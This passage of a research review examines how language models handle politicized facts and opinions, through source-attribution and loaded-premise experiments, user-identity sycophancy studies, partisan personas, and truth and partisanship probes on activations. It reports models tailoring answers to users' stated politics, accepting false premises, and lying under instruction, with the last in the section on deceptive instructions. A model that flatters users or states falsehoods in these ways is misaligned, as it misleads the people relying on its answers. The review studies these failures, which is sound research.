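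These results can both hold, because the studies used different questions and one asked for predictions while the other assigned a persona. They do mean that researchers should check a model's estimate of a group's views against survey data on the particular question. Exaggerated estimates would affect persona experiments too. For example, a model that overestimates how firmly conservatives reject climate science will probably reject it too firmly when assigned a conservative persona.

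The survey data can also be ambiguous. In Motta's experiment, whether a majority of Republicans accepted human-caused climate change depended only on the question format. A model that answers "no" when asked whether most Republicans accept it would be right under only some of those formats.

### Giving the same text a different author

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) studied how naming a text's author in the prompt affects the ratings language models give it. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 social, political and health topics, 4,800 in total. All four models then rated every statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the other nine named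 an author, often falsely, such as "a person from China" or "Mistral, a LLM from France".

When no source was given, agreement averaged above 90 percent for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. The drop across all topics was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, at 6.2 points. On international politics, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok, 4.5 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.6 for o3-mini. Germani and Spitale found no such bias on the environmental topics, which included climate policy and responsibility for climate change.

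The written explanations suggest why the ratings fell. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 0.85 when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0 when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". Its explanation for the zero cited the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, and its reasoning included the expectation that a Chinese person would support that principle. A similar drop occurred with an American author. Grok rated an argument for universal public healthcare 0.95 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from the USA", with the explanation that the argument did not fit the American system.

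The models could have given those zeros without judging the texts to be false. The prompt that produced the statements asked each model for "the right position to hold", so many of the statements recommend a policy, such as public healthcare, as well as stating facts. The rating prompt asked only for agreement. A model could lower its rating because a factual claim was wrong, because it disagreed with the policy or because the argument was weak. In these examples, the rating also seems to have depended on whether the named author would plausibly hold the view. A single number cannot show which of these mattered. The agreement above 90 percent doesn't show that the statements were accurate either, since the models may have held similar positions.

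Germani and Spitale suggest that a model infers what the named author should think and then evaluates the text from that perspective. They add that developers may have trained models to echo official positions on sensitive subjects. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, favors a narrower reading of the examples, in which the rating depends on how well the position fits its supposed source.

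Loi summarizes a preregistered experiment that tested this idea on newer models by pairing the same sources with different texts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.36 when it was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. Its ratings of a civil-rights argument were almost equal for the two groups, at 0.74 and 0.72. A fixed preference for one group cannot produce that pattern, because it should give that group about the same advantage on every text. Poor fit between source and argument would explain it, although Loi notes that the experiment did not separate fit from other qualities of the sources, such as expertise.

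Paying attention to a source isn't always a bias, as Loi also argues. When a reader cannot check a claim, its source is evidence of whether it is true. This argument is weaker when the claim is a politicized fact that the model already knows. To test whether a source changes a model's judgment of such a fact, a researcher would have to ask the model whether one factual sentence is true and vary only the name attached to it.

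### Transferring the human wording experiment to models

The most direct test would repeat Kahan's evolution experiment with a model, asking for a politicized fact with and without a phrase such as "According to climate scientists". No published study appears to have done this, although several come close.

*ClimateX* (2023) tested whether models could tell how confident human experts were in statements about the climate, and found shortcomings. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the credibility of three statements according to the present scientific consensus, but it used that framing for all three, so there were no ratings without it for comparison. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) presented climate facts and myths at each of four levels of user concern or skepticism. This varied the person asking, whereas Kahan's design varied whose view the question was about.

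The survey design is simple enough to copy, and Kahan was not the first to use it. The 2012 General Social Survey had already compared the same two evolution statements, as NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* describes. A version for models could combine three elements:

- **Statements:** a politicized fact ("Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming"), a false rival ("Changes in the sun's output are the main cause of recent global warming"), and true and false statements about uncontroversial science, such as the size of electrons.
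- **Wording:** each statement in plain form and with "According to climate scientists" or "According to physicists" added.
- **Speaker and user:** the default assistant with a user who has revealed nothing, the assistant playing a skeptical radio host, and the default assistant with a user who has said that they doubt climate science.

Each prompt would go into a fresh conversation, with many repetitions and several paraphrases. For each combination of speaker and user, the researcher would calculate how much the added phrase raises accuracy on the climate statements, then subtract the corresponding rise on the uncontroversial ones:

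D = (A_climate − P_climate) − (A_other − P_other)

Here A is the share of correct answers with the attribution and P is the share with the plain wording. Suppose the radio host is right about the climate 20 percent of the time with the plain wording and 90 percent with the attribution, but is right about electrons 95 percent of the time with either. D would be 70 points, so the attribution would have raised accuracy only on the politicized subject.

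The explanations for a wrong answer predict different results:

| Explanation | Climate statements, plain wording | With "According to climate scientists" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model never learned the fact or the consensus | Guesses or errors in all three conditions | No improvement |
| The model is playing a persona | Wrong only as the radio host | Right, if the host concedes what scientists think |
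| The model is accommodating the asker | Wrong only with the skeptical user | Right, unless the model infers that the user also disputes the consensus |
| Training suppressed or replaced the fact | Wrong even for the default assistant | Right, if training left the model's account of scientists' views alone |
| The phrase acts as a cue to answer "true" | Any pattern | More "true" answers, including to the false statements |

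The false statements are needed to test the last possibility. If "According to climate scientists" makes a model more likely to accept that the sun is responsible, the phrase is lending authority to whatever follows it. Kahan included false but alarming statements in his climate test for a similar reason.

The researcher would also need to check that the model was answering the question about scientists, because the models in Nguyen and Salim's study often evaluated the claim itself. One way to check is to add items where the attribution is true but the claim is false, or the reverse. For example, "According to Ptolemy, the sun moves around the earth" is true as a statement about Ptolemy, so a model that labels it false has probably evaluated the claim about the sun.

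A negative result would be harder to interpret. The added phrase might make no difference because the model plays the radio host so thoroughly that the host denies there is a consensus. The experiment also could not show whether the prompt had changed what the model believes or only what it says.

Even if a model's answers in this experiment resemble those of survey respondents, the model may be a poor substitute for them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gave models a different experiment, first run on people, in which an expert says that the mechanism behind a religious or scientific belief is unknown or a mystery. When prompted to answer as human participants, the models started out about as confident as people. People became less confident in a religious belief after an expert called its mechanism a mystery, but the models' confidence barely fell. Similarly, a model answering as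 religious respondents could match their answers to the plain evolution statement but react differently to the added clause.

Asking what scientists believe may have little room to improve the default assistant's answers. In Timoneda's study, even Grok scored near the maximum on climate change when the user had revealed nothing, so asking about scientists could hardly have raised its score. The radio host and skeptical user conditions are more informative, and measuring the probability that the model assigns to "true" and "false" would detect shifts too small to change its answer.

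## Prompts that change the wording, the premise or the political identity

Asking what scientists or voters believe changes the subject of the question. Researchers can also keep the subject the same and change a political signal in the prompt, such as a loaded term, an assumption or a sentence about the person asking. They then measure whether the model's answer moves toward the side associated with that signal.

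The direction of the movement matters because models are sensitive to almost any change in a prompt, including the order of the options and how polite the request is. Changes of that kind should push answers left about as often as right, and so roughly cancel out over many questions. To detect a political effect, researchers write versions that lean in opposite directions, score all the answers on one political scale, and calculate:

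F = (average score with the pro-side signal) − (average score with the anti-side signal)

"Pro-side" is a label for one side of each issue, such as support for Ukraine or for immigrants. An F near zero means the signals made no systematic difference, and a positive F means the answers followed the signals.

### Contested terms, loaded premises and user profiles

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, applied this design to ten models using a dataset called POLI-SHIFT, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and three were closed: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The questions covered ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, although not every topic applied in every country.

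The models answered on a five-point scale. For the first two signals in the table, they also answered in short free text, which three of the ten models scored on the same scale.

| Signal | Pro-side example | Anti-side example | Average difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contested terms | Aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion" | Aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation" | 0.74 |
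| Premise | Immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits | Immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from Americans | 1.14 |
| User's stated ideology | "I am ... liberal" | "I am ... conservative" | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |

Every model's answers shifted in the predicted direction for both terms and premises. For contested terms, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also counted how often the two answers to a matched pair fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. The open-weight models reversed sides in 16.9 percent of pairs and the closed models in 4.2 percent. The closed models varied widely, with GPT-6 Luna reversing sides in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs and the other two in at most 0.9 percent. For the open-weight models' free-text answers, the reversal rate ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which model did the scoring, so the exact rate deserves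 less weight than the direction of the shifts.

Even the contested terms change more than the wording, since "unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began. A model that classifies the invasion as unprovoked might reasonably express stronger support for aid when the question mentions this. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as sensitivity to politically loaded wording, not to synonyms.

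The premise result is harder to interpret because the two versions make different claims. Whether immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits is a separate empirical question from whether immigration lowers wages, so a model can agree with both claims without contradicting itself.

In the multiple-choice format, the researchers reversed the scores for anti-side statements, so that disagreement counted as a pro-side answer. The open-weight models' agreement averaged 4.29 for pro-side statements and 2.47 for anti-side statements. Reversing the second figure gives 3.53 (6 minus 2.47), and the measured effect of 0.76 is the gap between 4.29 and 3.53. On average, the models took the pro side on both sets of statements, but less firmly on the anti-side set. A model with one fixed set of views would give the same result if some of the anti-side statements were partly true.

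In the free-text format, the premise was built into the question, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers the question as written will explain how, and its explanation will probably score as anti-immigration. Averaged across the ten models, premises shifted answers by about 1.55 points in free text but only 0.73 in multiple choice, while contested terms shifted them by 0.55 in free text and 0.92 in multiple choice. Premises therefore had the larger effect only in the format where the question presupposed them.

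For the third signal, the researchers combined five attributes (ideology, race, gender, age and education) into 2,700 user profiles and placed each profile before a question from a national election survey, leaving the question's wording unchanged. Eight models gave usable results. Stated ideology explained 10 to 37 percent of the variation in a model's answers after controlling for the other attributes, topic and country, and no other attribute explained more than 2 percent. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found a related effect on political questionnaires when they varied who the asker claimed to be.

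A user's political label and a user's stated opinion can affect the same model very differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* compares the two in 13 models, using 450 policy dilemmas and a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Llama 3.3 70B's answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users differed by 4.6 points when the prompt gave only a label and 10.3 points when it gave only an opinion. For Kimi K2.5, the label made a difference of 15.8 points, but a stated opinion pushed its answers 5.2 points away from the user. Models more affected by labels tended to be less affected by opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). A test that uses only one of these signals could therefore miss a model's strong response to the other. The prompts with labels also told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with that background, which may have encouraged it to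 tailor the answer.

### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

POLI-SHIFT has no answer key, so it can show that a model's answer changed but not that the model abandoned something it knew. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) first measured what the models knew. Its facts came from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool for which the parties themselves state whether they support or oppose each of 38 proposals. The study used the positions of four parties in the 2024 European election and tested GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, in German.

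For each position, the researchers asked two direct questions, one correctly answered yes and the other no. For example, the far-right AfD supports permanent border controls between EU countries, so the pair was "Is it true that the AfD is in favor?" and "Is it true that the AfD is not in favor?" Each model answered both questions three times, giving six answers per position. The researchers classed the model's belief as false, weak, moderate or strong based on how many of the six answers were correct.

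Asking in both directions guards against a model's tendency to agree. A model that always answered yes would get three of the six questions right and count as having a weak belief. This mattered for GPT-4o, which was right on 89.5 percent of the questions that called for a yes but only 63.6 percent of those that called for a no.

The researchers then asked loaded questions, which treat a false claim as fact. One question was whether voters resented the fact that the AfD opposed permanent border controls. Answering either yes or no accepts the false premise, so a good answer has to point out that the AfD supports the controls. Llama replied that many voters seemed angry about the party's opposition.

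Human annotators sorted the replies into those that rejected the falsehood, those that accepted it and those too vague to classify. An admission of not knowing counted as a rejection. Overall, GPT-4o rejected the falsehood in 38.1 percent of replies, Llama in 20.7 percent and Mistral in 10.4 percent. GPT-4o's results depended strongly on what it knew:

| Correct direct answers, out of six | Belief group | GPT-4o's most common result over three replies to a loaded question |
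| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | False | Accepted the falsehood every time (85% of questions) |
| 2–3 | None or weak | Accepted it every time (41%) |
| 4–5 | Moderate | Accepted it every time (31%) |
| 6 | Strong and correct | Rejected it every time (53%) |

Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it failed to reject the falsehood at least once on 47 percent of the loaded questions. Mistral did worse, accepting the falsehood all three times on a third of the loaded questions about facts it had answered perfectly. Llama's direct answers were only 51 percent correct, about what guessing would produce, so some of its apparent knowledge may have been luck.

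Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to how people avoid contradicting each other to be polite. The preference for yes on direct questions fits that explanation. But a simpler explanation also fits, that the models answered the loaded question as if it asked about voters' feelings.

A loaded question favors a wrong answer, so the models may have known the facts even when they answered incorrectly.

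The study's result may not hold for newer models or for politicized facts. All three models it tested date from 2024, and current ones may reject false premises much more often. The facts it used are about politics but are rarely disputed. Germans disagree about border controls, for example, but hardly anyone disputes that the AfD wants them. A question that assumes the sun caused recent warming would contain both a false premise and a partisan signal, and the two could have different effects.

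### Giving the model a side

Political scientists attribute some of people's wrong answers to *motivated reasoning*, in which a person works toward the conclusion they want instead of following the evidence. Researchers can test a model for this by assigning it a partisan identity and checking whether it judges evidence more favorably when the evidence helps that side. Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with assigned personas show human-like motivated reasoning.

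Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, got a different result when they left the personas out. They tested ten models on four political experiments that were published between 2013 and 2016 and had 8,558 human participants. In one of the original experiments, people read a summary of a 2007 US energy law. Some expected to have to justify their party affiliation later, and their opinions moved toward their party's position.

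Pate and colleagues checked whether the experimental conditions that raised or lowered human support did the same for each model. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The values ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three of the 22 they could calculate were significantly positive. They could not calculate the other 18 because the models too often gave no usable answer.

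These findings can be reconciled. The human participants belonged to parties, so reminding them of their affiliation gave them something to defend. A model with no assigned party has no such reason to change its answers. Pate and colleagues suggest that any motivations a model displays may depend heavily on its persona.

However, a subset of models given demographic personas still did not reproduce the human pattern when the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes was repeated. Reproducing it is a demanding standard, since a partisan persona could distort a model's judgment of evidence without making the model respond to every condition as people do.

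Pate and colleagues also asked people and models to rate how strong the arguments for and against a policy were, and compared these ratings with their support for the policy. Among people, the two were strongly correlated across conditions (0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that asked). The correlations were 0.67 and 0.66 for o3-mini, and 0.53 and 0.39 for GPT-4o mini. If a model's opinion does not follow from its own assessment of the arguments, the two are less likely to express one underlying view.

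Partisan personas do not always make a model much worse at checking facts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers from GPT-5.1 and had 705 Americans use them on political headlines. The left-leaning version correctly labeled 88 to 91 percent of true headlines and 90 to 91 percent of false ones. The right-leaning version correctly labeled 80 to 86 percent of true headlines and 85 to 91 percent of false ones.

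The persona may not explain even that small gap, because the researchers also limited each version to news outlets that matched its politics. They told both versions to cite fact-checking sites where possible, which probably kept them accurate. The overall scores also don't measure motivated reasoning, which would appear as a difference in scores between headlines that help the persona's party and those that hurt it.

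Older experiments also found partisan gaps. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) reports that every model but Qwen 2.5 made fewer correct judgments in a misinformation task when given Republican personas than when given Democratic ones. Naming the speaker's party can have a similar effect without any persona. In a test described in *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Llama 2 70B judged whether politicians' statements were true. Adding the speaker's party raised its accuracy on Democrats' statements from 48 to 74 percent and lowered it on Republicans' statements from 60 to 57 percent. Llama 2 is several generations old, so these numbers are mainly useful as evidence that a party label can alter a factual judgment.

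A persona and a user's identity can also affect the same answer. The study of 450 policy dilemmas assigned political personas to five of its models. The persona accounted for 11 to 25 percent of the variation in where a model's answers fell on the political scale, but for at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far a user could move them. A model playing a conservative therefore started further to the right but still shifted toward its user by about as much as it did without the persona.

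### Whether facts resist these signals better than opinions

Most of the large shifts concern policy, where there is no correct answer for the model to abandon. Timoneda offers the cleanest comparison with facts, because the same six systems met the same kinds of scripted users on every topic. On abortion, the systems followed very different policies:

- OpenAI's GPT took a position for every user and matched it to the user's own.
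- Grok moved toward conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers.
- Claude took a position with 35 percent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else.
- Gemma declined to take a position with anyone.

Of the six models, only Grok changed its position on climate change. The other five were able to adapt to users, since all six agreed with them about whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

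The same five systems also gave stable answers on Nazism, which Timoneda included as a morally settled question. Developers have good reason to treat both Nazism and climate change as closed questions. The answers on climate change may be stable because training taught the systems not to change them, rather than because the systems know the facts. The systems might change their answers on an equally well-supported fact that has attracted less attention.

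Some apparent reversals on factual questions are changes of emphasis. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, and it answered yes. After a short counterargument, it answered that democracy was not the main motivation. But both replies mentioned corruption, unemployment, dignity and the wish for political change, so the model gave much the same account of events and changed only which cause it put first. Scoring only yes or no would count this as a complete reversal.

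### What a change in the answer reveals

Suppose that a model's support for aid to Ukraine averages 4.5 when the prompt uses the phrase "unprovoked invasion" and 2.5 when it uses "special military operation". F is 2 points, so the answer depends on the signal. A model could produce these scores if it favors the aid and softens its answer for a user who sounds opposed, or if it opposes the aid and softens its answer for a user who sounds supportive. It could also produce them if it has no position and constructs one each time from the words in the prompt.

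A neutral version of the question doesn't settle which answer reflects a model's real view. POLI-SHIFT used questions from national election surveys as its baseline. Pro-side prompts moved answers 0.74 points from that baseline, and anti-side prompts moved them 0.23. The smaller anti-side shift doesn't establish that the models' real views lie closer to that side, because the survey items are different questions from the ones with loaded terms and premises, and their own wording may also affect the answers.

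The language of a prompt can also change the stance a model expresses. When Alali and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about the dispute between Greece and Türkiye over the Aegean islands, the model sided with Greece in Greek and with Türkiye in Turkish. Asking in English adds a third answer but doesn't show which of the three, if any, is the model's own.

A stable answer doesn't prove knowledge either, because it could come from a false belief or from training to repeat an official position. Alali and colleagues tested nine models on 24 issues, first with direct questions and then with counterarguments, arguments for both sides, reversed questions and translations. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these changed the model's stance. When asked whether China respects the rights of minorities, GPT-5 consistently answered no and DeepSeek consistently answered yes, so at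 least one of these stable answers is wrong.

In POLI-SHIFT, Gemini gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of the prompts with user profiles, and it failed to answer more often when the profile was conservative. The researchers reasonably left Gemini out of that analysis, but a model that fails to answer one group more often than another is still responding to the user's political identity, even if the answers it does give never change.

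Behavior can establish more when a question has a known answer. Lachenmaier and colleagues showed that GPT-4o could correctly answer a direct question and then fail to use that answer when a question presupposed the opposite. They did not test whether accepting the falsehood changed what the model asserted next. A researcher could check by asking the direct question again later in the same conversation. If the model then stated the party's real position, the false premise had not permanently displaced the fact. Finding out what the model represented while writing the earlier reply would still require looking at its activations.

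## Reading truth and political viewpoint from a model's activations

A model that accepts a false premise may still represent the correct fact while it writes its reply. Researchers look for this hidden information with probes, small classifiers that take as input only the model's activations, not the text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare probing to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes the claim they are thinking about.

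A probe trained on true and false statements measures truth, and one trained on text by Democrats and Republicans measures political viewpoint. The two measurements are easy to confuse on politicized facts because the correct answer is usually also one party's answer.

### How a truth probe works

The procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is typical:

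1. Collect true and false statements. The simplest set in the study has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
2. Run each sentence through the model and save the activations at one layer and one token. Layers are successive stages of computation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 of them, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers usually pick the final token, since by then the model has processed the whole sentence.
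3. Fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers so that true statements score high and false ones score low.
4. Test the probe on statements it was not trained on, preferably about other topics. A probe that works only on cities may have learned something about geography.

The formula for the probe's output is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − μ)))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of h over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Researchers call w the truth direction because shifting a model's activations along it raises the score.

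In this made-up example, a model has only two activations per token, and μ = (1, 2) and w = (2, 1).

| Statement | h | h − μ | w · (h − μ) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human activity is the main cause of recent warming | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| The sun is the main cause of recent warming | (0.2, 1.8) | (−0.8, −0.2) | −1.8 | 0.14 |

The 0.92 is the probe's estimate of the probability that the first statement belongs with the true statements in the training set, not the model's confidence in the claim.

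Researchers often summarize a probe's performance as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

The choice of statements matters as much as the formula. For *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) had a language model write 4,596 pairs of true and false statements from Wikipedia articles, making each false statement by slightly editing the true one. In one pair, the true statement calls *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film and the false one calls it a romantic comedy. They also set aside 230 whole articles for testing. Both steps make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognizing a subject or a style of writing.

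In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced the first influential method, which did not use labels. It searched a model's activations for a logically consistent reading, one that gave a statement and its negation opposite values. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labeled statements. Marks and Tegmark then found that a single direction could separate true from false statements across several topics and sentence structures, and that altering activations along it changed whether the model called a statement true. *How well do truth probes generalise* tested truth probes on three sizes of Llama 2, and they seemed to generalize better in the larger models.

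### What a truth probe might be reading instead

The early probes did not generalize to negated sentences. The statements Azaria and Mitchell used included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added negated sentences in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

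A probe might also be measuring how likely a sentence is to appear in ordinary text. People write that Paris is in France far more often than that it is in Australia, so a probe that detected unusual sentences would do well on statements about where cities are. Negated statements help to expose this too, because a sentence like "Paris is not in Australia" is true but hardly anyone would write it.

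Poulis and colleagues traced the negation problem through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on plain sentences about cities was nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it almost always scored false sentences above true ones. It may have been detecting whether the city and country belonged together and ignoring the word "not". In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences also worked on negated ones. A near-perfect score on sentences like those in the training set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth.

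The method without labels has a deeper problem, because a statement can have properties other than truth that its negation lacks. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of being believed by most Westerners, and Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023. A consistent Republican who agrees with a statement also disagrees with its negation, so "a Republican would agree" meets the method's requirement as well as "true" does.

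Labels narrow down what a reading could mean, but they don't settle it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can only label settled claims, and that the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A high reading for the claim that humans are causing global warming could mean that the model represents the claim as true, or only as something scientists accept. Kahan's reworded survey questions had the same ambiguity.

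Low readings are hard to interpret too. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country, then tested it on lists of five cities. Its AUC was 0.57, barely better than guessing, but a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. Many political claims also require combining several facts, so a truth probe trained on simple sentences could miss information the model has. Training on more varied statements may help. Junteng Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes generalized better after training on more than 40 datasets.

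The boundary a probe learns between "true" and "not true" also depends on how researchers label the training statements. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues trained probes on 16 open models using true statements, false statements, and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They first labeled the invented statements "not true", then relabeled them "true" and retrained the probes. The retrained probes rejected up to 32.7 percent of the real facts that the original probes had accepted. Relabeling statements about well-known fiction, such as where Bikini Bottom is located, had much less effect.

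Dies and colleagues describe this as instability in the model's beliefs, but in this part of the study only the probe's labels changed, not the model's activations. The result does show that the model represents unfamiliar claims much like true ones. A probe could therefore give an obscure political claim a high truth score because the model has never encountered it.

### When the prompt changes the reading

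Most of these probes were trained on bare statements, but people usually ask models questions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements also performed much worse on the questions. A researcher who applies such a probe to a political conversation may be measuring the change of format.

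Adding a premise before a statement can also shift a probe's truth reading for that statement, as Schouten and colleagues showed in 2025. Some of these shifts are desirable, since a model should judge a wet street more likely after reading that it has rained. But if the truth reading for human-caused warming falls after a user writes that natural cycles caused the recent warming, the model may have treated the user's claim as evidence, or the probe may be tracking what is assumed in the conversation.

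An instruction to lie may offer a cleaner test, because it calls for an answer that differs from what the model represents as true. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge statements with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive, or no instruction about honesty. With the deceptive instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97 percent to 10 percent. Mistral 7B mostly ignored the instruction and was still right 92 percent of the time.

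Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The probes worked with all three instructions, which the researchers take as a sign that the model still represents the fact and changes only its answer. They may be right, but this experiment can't establish it. When a model lies consistently, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer also predicts the truth if its output is flipped. The probe could therefore be detecting either the fact or the false answer the model is about to give.

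The study also used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, which are often easier to interpret. Compared with the neutral prompt, instructions to be honest changed these features little, while instructions to deceive changed them sharply, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama. These changes show that the model processed the instruction to deceive differently, but it may still have represented the facts.

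A probe can disagree with a model's answer without the model being deceptive. In 2023, Kevin Liu and colleagues documented three kinds of disagreement between truth probes and models' answers, and found that the probes were often better calibrated when the models were uncertain. If a source is well calibrated, the statements it rates as 70 percent likely, for example, are true about 70 percent of the time. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 45 percent and the probe gives it 70 percent. Rounding both to yes or no makes the model look as if it is hiding a belief, when it may only be expressing its uncertainty poorly.

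The model's internal judgment can also change from moment to moment. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) found that models took back wrong answers only when their activations indicated that they "believed" the answer was wrong while writing it. This belief often differed from the knowledge they showed when asked simple factual questions, and steering it changed whether they took the answer back. A probe applied to a reply might therefore correctly detect a temporary belief that conflicts with the model's stored knowledge.

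### Four tests of whether a reading is a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four to language models. They probed both the main stream of activations and individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

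| Criterion | What it requires | Example with global warming | Mendozza and Søgaard's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Readings are right on settled questions where the model should have true beliefs | "The 2000s were warmer than the 1990s" reads as true | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Readings follow logic and survive rewording | If "Humans are the main cause" reads as true, its negation reads as false | Moderate |
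| Uniformity | The same method works across subjects | A probe trained on cities and films also works on the climate | Consistent directions after training on diverse data |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Pushing "Carbon dioxide warms the planet" toward false changes the model's advice on emissions | Steering along probe directions reliably changed behavior |

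These results are some evidence that truth probes detect more than sentence form. The uniformity result is compatible with the failures Poulis and colleagues found, because they trained each probe on a single type of task. Moderate coherence is a more serious limitation for political work. If rewording a claim about the climate can change the probe's reading, researchers need to test many versions of the claim before attributing a belief to the model.

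The accuracy test also limits which political questions a probe can help with. Herrmann and Levinstein say a good test set can't include "climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050" because the answer is not settled. A probe will still produce a score for that claim, or for a claim about how much a carbon tax would slow growth. Researchers can check whether the score is consistent with the probe's other scores, but not whether it is right.

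Testing whether a model uses a belief is difficult because the belief can affect its behavior in many ways. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain while pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If it then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation to give advice. A model whose goal was to get someone wet would use the same belief to advise against an umbrella, so researchers also need some idea of the model's goal.

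### Probes for political viewpoint

A political probe works the same way, but its labels are party or ideology instead of truth. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed the attention heads of three open models and found directions that track how liberal or conservative a perspective is. Similar perspectives were closer together in the models' activations.

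In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probes performed close to chance in the earliest layers and reached an AUC above 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, which Tam used for the later experiments, the AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 in a more conservative test on tweets left out of training. The average scores of Republican and Democratic tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart.

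When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about partisanship than its answers show. But the probe's AUC measures how well its scores rank pairs of tweets, while accuracy measures how often the label is right. The probe also learned from a large set of labeled tweets, while the model got no examples. A stricter test would leave all the tweets by some politicians out of the training data and test the probe on those, to check that it hasn't learned individual writing habits.

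The probe classifies texts by who wrote them, and a model can recognize a Republican's tweet without agreeing with it. Tam used sparse autoencoders to examine the probe's direction. Of the ten features that mattered most, five responded to recognizable partisan content, including one for complaints about the tax authorities, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy. The probe therefore seems to pick up a mixture of topic, vocabulary and opinion.

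Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single left–right scale mixes different concepts. They divided politics into four dimensions:

- economic: equality or markets
- diplomatic: global or national priorities
- civil: liberty or authority
- social: progress or tradition

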